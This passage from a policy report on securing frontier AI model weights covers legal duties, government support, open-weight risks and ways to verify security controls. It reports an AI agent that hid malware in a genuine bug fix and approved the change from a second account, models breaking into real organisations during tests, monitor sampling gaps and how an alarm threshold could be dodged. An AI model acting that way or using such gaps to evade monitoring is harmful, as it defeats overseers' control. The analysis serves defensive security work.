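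In an outside evaluation, the company that configures the test is responsible for errors in the test's settings. But the developer chooses the tester, supplies a model that can break into other companies, and often removes the model's safeguards so that the test will show its full abilities. The developer also knows the most about what the model might try, so it should confirm that the test system is isolated from outside systems before it hands over access. If the model enters another company's systems, that company did not accept the risk and has the strongest claim to compensation from both the tester and the developer.

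Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026) proposes a legal duty for evaluators, and anyone else with privileged access that they could misuse, to maintain security that matches the sensitivity of the access and the harm a breach could cause. This is the right principle, but a small non-profit group can't build defences against a foreign intelligence service. It could instead work inside the developer's own protected systems, but it would then be somewhat less independent, because the developer would control what it sees. Security is a good reason to keep the weights away from outside testers, but a much weaker reason for the developer to decide which employees they may talk to.

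API customers have similar duties on a smaller scale. A customer should store its keys safely, give each program its own key and cancel any it no longer needs. If it builds an agent, it also decides which files and accounts the agent can reach, and the model developer usually can't tell whether those permissions are sensible.

### Legal duties to secure models

Article 55(1)(d) of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The duty covers the physical infrastructure even if a cloud company owns it, so a model provider that rents its machines has to obtain adequate protection through its contracts.

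The EU's Code of Practice, which developers may sign to show how they comply, explains what "adequate" involves. A signatory sets a security goal that names the attackers it intends to stop, including outsiders who don't work for a state, insiders, and any others it expects. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for an imaginary developer, shows how a company might apply this. Its measures for unreleased weights include encryption, limits on unmonitored staff access, and protection against insiders. For a model that could carry out damaging cyberattacks by itself, it sets a goal of SL3 before development. METR warns that the example's measures may not be sufficient.

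The Code suits a staged approach because it lets developers phase in measures as a model becomes more capable. It also exempts any model less capable than one already available for download, which makes sense for secrecy because a thief would gain little from stealing such a model. However, each developer sets its own security goal, and it has to defend against states only if it expects them to attack. Given the evidence of the past two years, a leading developer could hardly claim not to expect such attacks.

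California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more on disclosure. It applies most fully to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish and follow a framework that explains, among other things, how it protects unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders and outsiders. The state can seek up to $1 million for a violation. That is less than the $3 million annual cost of better security in the example above, so the fine alone would not change the operator's or developer's choice.

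SB 53 as passed also has an odd gap in its reporting rules. Developers must report the theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. A stolen model might not hurt anyone for years, and by then a report would be too late to help other developers close the same route. Anthropic's proposal would require a report within 15 days of discovering any unauthorised removal of a covered model's weights, whether or not anyone was hurt. Governments should adopt that change whatever they decide about the rest of the proposal, since it would add little burden and let them count thefts that they currently can't.

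New York's RAISE Act, which was amended to bring it close to California's law, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It also requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that covers the security of their weights, and it gives them 72 hours to report an incident.

None of these laws requires a developer to reach a particular RAND level, and all of them place the main duty on the developer. Other laws regulate the hosts, including the EU's NIS2 directive on cybersecurity, which covers cloud companies and data centres, but they set general standards and were not written to protect model weights from top intelligence agencies. The EU AI Act divides duties between the companies that provide models, those that build systems on them and those that use the systems. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that this division works poorly for agents because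 each company depends on the others to disclose what they know. Neither the model's developer nor the business using the agent can judge the whole risk alone, because the developer knows how someone might trick the agent while the business knows which passwords it holds.

Some proposals would give governments more say over the standard. Recommendations that California's governor released on 18 November would have the state, not the companies, set baseline safety standards and would let it order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to Random Lengths News. Ziosi (2026) points out in *Trust but Verify* that California's choices matter beyond the state. US senators have discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers take reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). Such a "duty of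 care" could cover weak security without a list of controls that soon goes out of date, but developers would not know exactly what they had to do until an official or a court decided.

Anthropic has also drafted a federal bill, described in Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The government could block a model only by asking a judge, and only over a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. A court order can stop a developer from running a model but has no effect on a stolen copy, so the security duties have to prevent the theft. The bill would also override some state laws on incident reporting, which makes its own reporting rules more important.

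### What government is asked to supply

Governments can provide some security help that companies cannot buy. They know which foreign agencies are recruiting or probing, and they can check job applicants against intelligence files, which the SL5 standard says may be necessary for the most sensitive jobs. Rosen and Covino want the US National Security Agency (NSA) to offer voluntary threat detection to AI developers and to the data centres that hold their weights, as it already does for other industries. They also want the intelligence agencies to set up channels for sharing secret warnings quickly, and a reserve of experts with existing clearances who could help in a crisis.

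A classified warning is useful only if someone at the company is cleared to read it and able to act on it. If none of a developer's cleared staff runs its network, the engineers may get only an unexplained instruction to block an address or replace a supplier. Developers should therefore get clearances for a few senior security staff well before they need them.

Classified testing is further along. An executive order of June 2026 told a group of agencies led by the NSA to create a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before wider release. The White House has since said it will keep the scheme's details secret. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*, accepts that reviews of dangerous models are reasonable but wants the government to publish what triggers one. Export controls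 offer a precedent, because the government has long published the technical limits for encryption and computer hardware while keeping its assessment methods secret. Her argument is persuasive because developers can't prepare for a threshold they don't know.

Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced a bill on 10 November that would make AI model reviews compulsory. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the NSA would have 30 days to examine a model, extendable by another 30, and the developer would generally have to follow its recommendations before release. If the government missed the deadline, the developer could release the model. Gottheimer says outside testing organisations lack the capacity and clearances to do this work.

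These reviews would test whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. That shows how much damage a thief could do with the model, but not how easily he could steal it. A review before release also comes late, because the developer may already have used the model internally for months. Rosen and Covino point out that existing testing agreements seem to cover only models that companies plan to release, and they want the agreements extended to internal models. If the reviewers kept a copy of the weights, spies would have another site to attack.

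*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026), which names no author, calls for hazard levels modelled on those for nuclear sites and disease laboratories. Federal standards bodies, national laboratories and security agencies would set the safeguards for each level and publish them within six months. Federal examiners would then work inside the leading developers, with full access to facilities and models, to test whether the safeguards protect each model from theft and misuse.

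Full access of this kind would fill the largest gap in the table's "who can check" column, because examiners would not depend on the developer to choose what they see. The proposal's liability rules are narrower, applying to AI for high-risk military and intelligence missions. They would expose companies to penalties for hiding serious risks, recklessly ignoring warnings or misrepresenting their systems. They wouldn't cover a developer that lost an ordinary commercial model through poor security. The proposal also doesn't call for the government to share threat intelligence or vet companies' staff, so examiners might find a weakness that the developer lacked the legal power to fix.

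The US government would struggle to carry out any of these plans with its present civilian staff. The Commerce Department's centre for testing AI has a budget of $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). The centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Rosen and Covino ask for at least $84 million a year. The NSA has far more money and more people with clearances, but it would have to divert both from other work, and its secrecy would make it hard for the public to know whether developers had improved.

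### When the user holds the weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, whoever runs the model becomes responsible for checking that the file is genuine, securing the server and preventing misuse. The weights no longer need to be kept secret. Microsoft and NVIDIA issued joint guidance on this in October 2026. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* explains that users can alter or remove a published model's safety behaviour, and that the original developer can no longer enforce safeguards on every copy.

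The two companies advise users to establish where a file came from before testing how it behaves. A user should check the publisher's signature, and record the model's integrity as an open risk if there is no signature. Testing is a poor substitute because a backdoor stays hidden until its trigger appears. Researchers at the security company ProjectDiscovery showed this with an open model from Alibaba. Using a public dataset and one rented graphics chip, they trained it to hand over a project's passwords when a particular trigger appeared. Users also need to load files carefully, since some model formats can run code when opened.

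Nobody can update published weights on every machine, so Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend surrounding the model with controls that the business running it can change quickly, such as input and output filters, access restrictions and rate limits. This satisfies Anderson and Moore's principle better than most arrangements, since the same business installs the controls and bears much of the loss. But developers often don't disclose an open model's training data, so the business can't judge whether anyone tampered with it.

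## How to check that an upgrade works

When a developer announces a cap on the data leaving its data centres, it may mean that it has installed the cap, that the cap held in a test, or that the cap would stop the attackers it was meant for. Each claim needs different evidence, and the first can be true even when the third is false.

| Claim | Evidence for an egress limit | What the evidence can miss |
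|---|---|---|
| The developer has installed it | Settings read from the equipment at each exit, and attestation of the software that enforces the cap | An exit that nobody listed |
| It works when tested | Hired attackers try to send out a large dummy file | Methods the testers did not try, or had no permission to use |
| It would stop the intended attacker | A comparison with that attacker's real operations | Operations that never became public |

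### Checking that a control is switched on

Evidence that an upgrade is installed is the easiest kind to collect, because software can read most settings every day. But someone has to check every route by which traffic reaches the model, as Anthropic learned with its filters for biological weapons content. From May 2025 to April 2026, these filters did not run on traffic from the outside contractors who rate its models' answers. This affected 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says that about 50,000 people had this unfiltered access, and that the setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have flagged. That record would therefore have shown no alerts whether or not anyone had misused the model. Anthropic later searched the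 transcripts it had kept and found no worrying misuse.

Those filters protect against misuse rather than theft, but an alarm on outgoing data could fail in the same way. Operators can detect such failures by regularly sending test data through every route that the control must catch, and treating a missing alert as a fault. A weekly test would have found Anthropic's gap within days.

A control can also be on but cover very little, and a statement that it is in place doesn't show this. Anthropic's monitoring of its staff's AI use samples some kinds of traffic heavily, but it checks only 0.2% of one broad category of requests in which models use tools. If a misbehaving agent makes 100 such requests and the monitor samples each one independently, there is about an 18% chance that it examines at least one.

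Hired attackers find faults that a list of settings would not show. A METR researcher spent three weeks in February and March attacking Anthropic's monitoring and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. A test that finds nothing is harder to interpret than one that shows the company what to repair.

### What thirty failed attacks prove

Suppose that testers make 30 independent attempts to reach a model's weights and all of them fail. If each attempt has a probability p of success, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance drops to 5%:

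(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

For 30 attempts the bound is about 10%. The table uses the exact formula, and its last column gives the chance that an attacker with that success rate gets in at least once in ten tries.

| Attempts, all failed | Upper bound on the success rate | Chance of at least one success in ten tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 95% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 100 | 3% | 26% |
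| 300 | 1% | 9.5% |

The true rate may be far lower than the bound, but the test can't show that. More attempts would help, but if a serious attempt occupies five testers for a month, 30 attempts take 12.5 person-years and 300 take 125. Hardly any company would pay for that, so full-scale exercises alone can't support a claim that attackers succeed less than 1% of the time.

If one team sends 30 deceptive emails in a week using the same trick each time, that is closer to one attempt than 30. If the testers get in on the twelfth attempt and the developer repairs the fault, the developer should restart the count, because the earlier attempts tested a different system.

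The bound applies only to attackers like the testers. Hired testers work under a contract and within the law, so they don't bribe engineers, threaten families or spend two years getting an agent hired. They also seldom have a stock of unknown flaws in chips and operating systems. Thirty failed attempts by such a team are decent evidence that the upgrade would stop criminals with similar skills, but very little evidence that it would stop a state.

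A developer can narrow this gap by giving the testers what a state could probably obtain. It might give them an engineer's laptop and password, the source code of its access system, or control of one server, and see how far they get. The testers then start with access that a state might spend years of espionage obtaining, and the exercise tests whether the inner defences hold once an attacker is past the outer ones. It does not test whether a state could defeat the inner defences by a method the testers don't know.

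To check that an upgrade works, the developer has to compare its defences with real attacks. An analyst takes a documented attack and works out which control, if any, would have interrupted each step. Using the Bangladesh Bank theft, for example, a developer could ask what someone with an approver's password and laptop could do before anyone noticed. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) similarly argues that AI testing should be based on realistic threats rather than abstract skill.

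There is too little public evidence to make this comparison for the strongest attackers because, as RAND's experts warned, most well-resourced state attacks stay secret. Intelligence agencies probably hold the best evidence. Until they share it, a claim to have reached SL4 or SL5 is an expert judgement, and a developer should present it as one.

### Why a pass expires

Some firms have lost data within months of passing a card-security assessment. AI developers have another reason to distrust old results, because RAND defines its security levels by the attackers they should stop. If attackers improve, a developer can drop a level even if its defenses stay the same.

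AI is helping them to improve. Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, told a House subcommittee in June 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos was the first model to complete every task in CyBench, a widely used hacking test. He said a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had also solved a complex cyber range (a simulated network for practising attacks) built by the UK AI Security Institute. He stressed that these results continued a long trend and should not have surprised anyone, which is a reason to plan now for the next ones.

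In May 2026 the Institute also estimated that the length of task models complete 80% of the time in METR's tests doubles every 4.2 months, where length means the time a skilled person would need. If attackers' tools improve at that rate, they can handle tasks 1.6 times as long after three months, 2.7 times as long after six and about seven times as long after a year. A developer that tests once a year would therefore spend the last months before each test relying on a result from when attackers' tools were much less capable.

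This doesn't mean seven times as many thefts, because succeeding on a test task is different from succeeding against a guarded company, where staff may notice an intruder and respond. Defenders can also use the same models to find weaknesses in their own systems. But the trend is fast enough that a yearly schedule taken from the card industry looks too slow.

Evidence from outside the practice networks supports the same conclusion. In late July the Institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times, with several models that had real internet access and had their normal safeguards removed. In ten runs the models took action against real targets. In the most serious case, the agent tried to plant malware in an open-source project. It hid the malicious code inside a genuine bug fix and approved the change from a second account it controlled. The change would have passed a check that only counted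 approvals. A developer that last tested its checks on outside code in the spring should probably test them again with this method.

Criminals and spies are also using AI at every stage of an attack. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, says attackers can now work faster, against more targets and with fewer resources. Anthropic considers this a bigger risk than the discovery of new software flaws, which gets more attention. If Anthropic is right, groups that RAND would have graded OC2 in 2024 may now be able to carry out some OC3 operations. Anthropic also expects attackers to be more tempted to steal weights as it closes the easier ways to copy its models through the API.

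How often to repeat a check should depend on the kind of evidence. Software can check settings daily and send test events weekly. Hired attackers should return after any major change to the system, after the release of a much better hacking model, and at least every six months. It will be hard to tell when a much better model has been released, because many public hacking tests are now so easy for leading models that their scores barely differ. The record of each pass should include the date, the version of the system and the AI tools that the testers had, so that readers can tell when the result is out of date.

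Automation could make frequent testing practical. On 6 October 2026 Anthropic met its goal of building an automated system that finds weaknesses in its safeguards at least as well as participants in its bug bounty programme. In 24 comparisons, covering eight questions on each of three generations of filters, the system beat the best human entry 23 times and matched it once. It took one to two days, while the bounties took weeks or months.

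This system tests filters meant to prevent biological weapons misuse, not defences against weight theft. A filter is much easier to test because a program can attack a copy thousands of times without endangering anything, whereas an automated attack on a live data centre could interrupt customers' service or create a real vulnerability. The agents that OpenAI used to probe its training environment during its autumn pause are a closer precedent for weight security, though OpenAI was testing whether models could escape rather than whether thieves could break in.

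### Who checks now

Outside reviewers have mostly checked what developers write about risk, and seldom whether their defences keep attackers out. Anthropic's reports have had some of the closest public scrutiny. In March, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage Anthropic's work. In May, METR (2026) published a review of one section of Anthropic's February Risk Report, on the risk that the company's models could automate research. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but found that Anthropic's evidence did not establish this. The company had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR based its own conclusion partly on its own tests of the model.

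That review is valuable because it shows that an outsider with private access will disagree in public. But neither review assessed the security of weights, and the policy requires outside review only in narrow circumstances. Under the version in force since July, Anthropic must commission a full review when a report both covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research and omits from its public version information readers need to judge the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can ask for a review at any other time. Zvi (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust did not request one for the August report, and thinks it should next time.

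Anthropic had Claude review the August report. It gave an instance of Mythos 5 access to internal documents, code and staff messages, more than most human reviewers get. The model may catch inconsistencies that people would miss in 186 pages, but a company's own product can't provide independent assurance.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) covered more companies in less depth. In December 2025 it scored the published safety frameworks of 12 developers against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. With each score, it gave quotations from the framework, the reasoning and a suggested improvement. Anthropic came top with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%.

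The study's "risk treatment" category covers security against theft and against a model copying itself out, along with safeguards against misuse. The median score in this category was 21%. The researchers found that companies tended to promise to develop protections later instead of specifying them, so an outsider can't tell in advance whether a planned upgrade would be enough. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit.

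Low scores on a demanding scale are not surprising in a young industry. A larger limitation is that the study grades written commitments, so a company could score well with broken controls, or badly because it never described its good ones. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, so its score applies to a version it no longer uses.

Governments are beginning to demand more. The European Commission sent requests for information in August 2026, when its powers to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models took effect. Unlike a voluntary reviewer, it can fine a company for false or incomplete answers, but the answers are still the company's own account. Illinois' SB 315 provides for audits from 2028. The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026 includes an outside auditor, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

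An audit can involve anything from reading a policy to trying to break in, and what the auditor does matters more than who commissions the audit. Swift took about four years to require independent assessments. If AI audits start with paperwork in 2028 and take as long to become demanding, demanding audits will arrive around 2032, too late for the models that developers expect to build before then.

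### How much to publish

Developers have reason to keep some details secret. A thief who knows that an alarm sounds when outgoing traffic stays above 80% of the cap for an hour can avoid it by keeping traffic at 79%. Anthropic described certain weaknesses in its monitoring only in the unredacted August report, partly to keep them out of the training data of future models, since it monitors those models too.

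Secrecy also protects a company from embarrassment, and outsiders can't tell which reason a company has for withholding something. In its February Risk Report, Anthropic gave the security of its weights about two pages out of more than 100, and redacted one appendix so heavily that even the title is missing. The July policy improves on this, because Anthropic now discloses that each redaction exists and aims to give a brief reason for it.

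The same problem arises with incidents. After Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests, members of Congress complained in a follow-up letter, published by Rep. Casar's office, that the company had not fully answered questions about its search for other cases. Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test runs, and the members asked which models, dates and kinds of test these covered, and whether the company could confirm that there were no more incidents. Those details matter because three incidents would be a high rate if only a few hundred of the runs could have reached the internet.

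Much of what outsiders need would give an attacker little help. A capable thief will assume that a leading developer caps outgoing data, so he learns almost nothing if the developer confirms it. A developer could publish which grade of attacker it tested against, who did the testing and when, what access the testers started with, how many attempts they made and how many succeeded. It could withhold alarm settings, network plans and any weakness it has not yet fixed. Openness can also earn some trust. Zvi had been sceptical of the Risk Reports but changed his mind because Anthropic revealed several alarming failures it could have kept quiet.

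Confidential review is the best compromise available for details that should stay secret. Under Anthropic's policy, a reviewer in the full process receives a nearly unredacted report and is asked to publish an assessment within 30 days. The reviewer can't reveal confidential information, but can say whether the redactions are reasonable and whether any disagreement rests on redacted information. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the people doing the work may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the Trust must approve the choice of reviewer. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it was also planning an independent METR review of the summer's incidents.

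Under this compromise, the public still has to trust someone. Anthropic proposes the reviewers, and experts in this small field may hesitate to offend a company they depend on for access. Each reviewer who takes away an unredacted report gives spies another place to look for it, so reviewers should read the most sensitive parts on the developer's premises. In February Anthropic promised the unredacted report to all employees with regular clearance, but by July it had narrowed this to at least 200 people, with a lightly redacted version for the rest. This change reduces the risk of a leak but leaves fewer people who could notice that a public claim is false.

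The policy has another weakness concerning theft. It calls for reviewers with experience testing AI models for dangerous abilities and tendencies, who may know little about network intrusions or physical security. Anthropic can divide a report among reviewers by expertise, and the Trust can request a review of a single section. Either could send the pages on weight security to professional network penetration testers and let them test the controls too.
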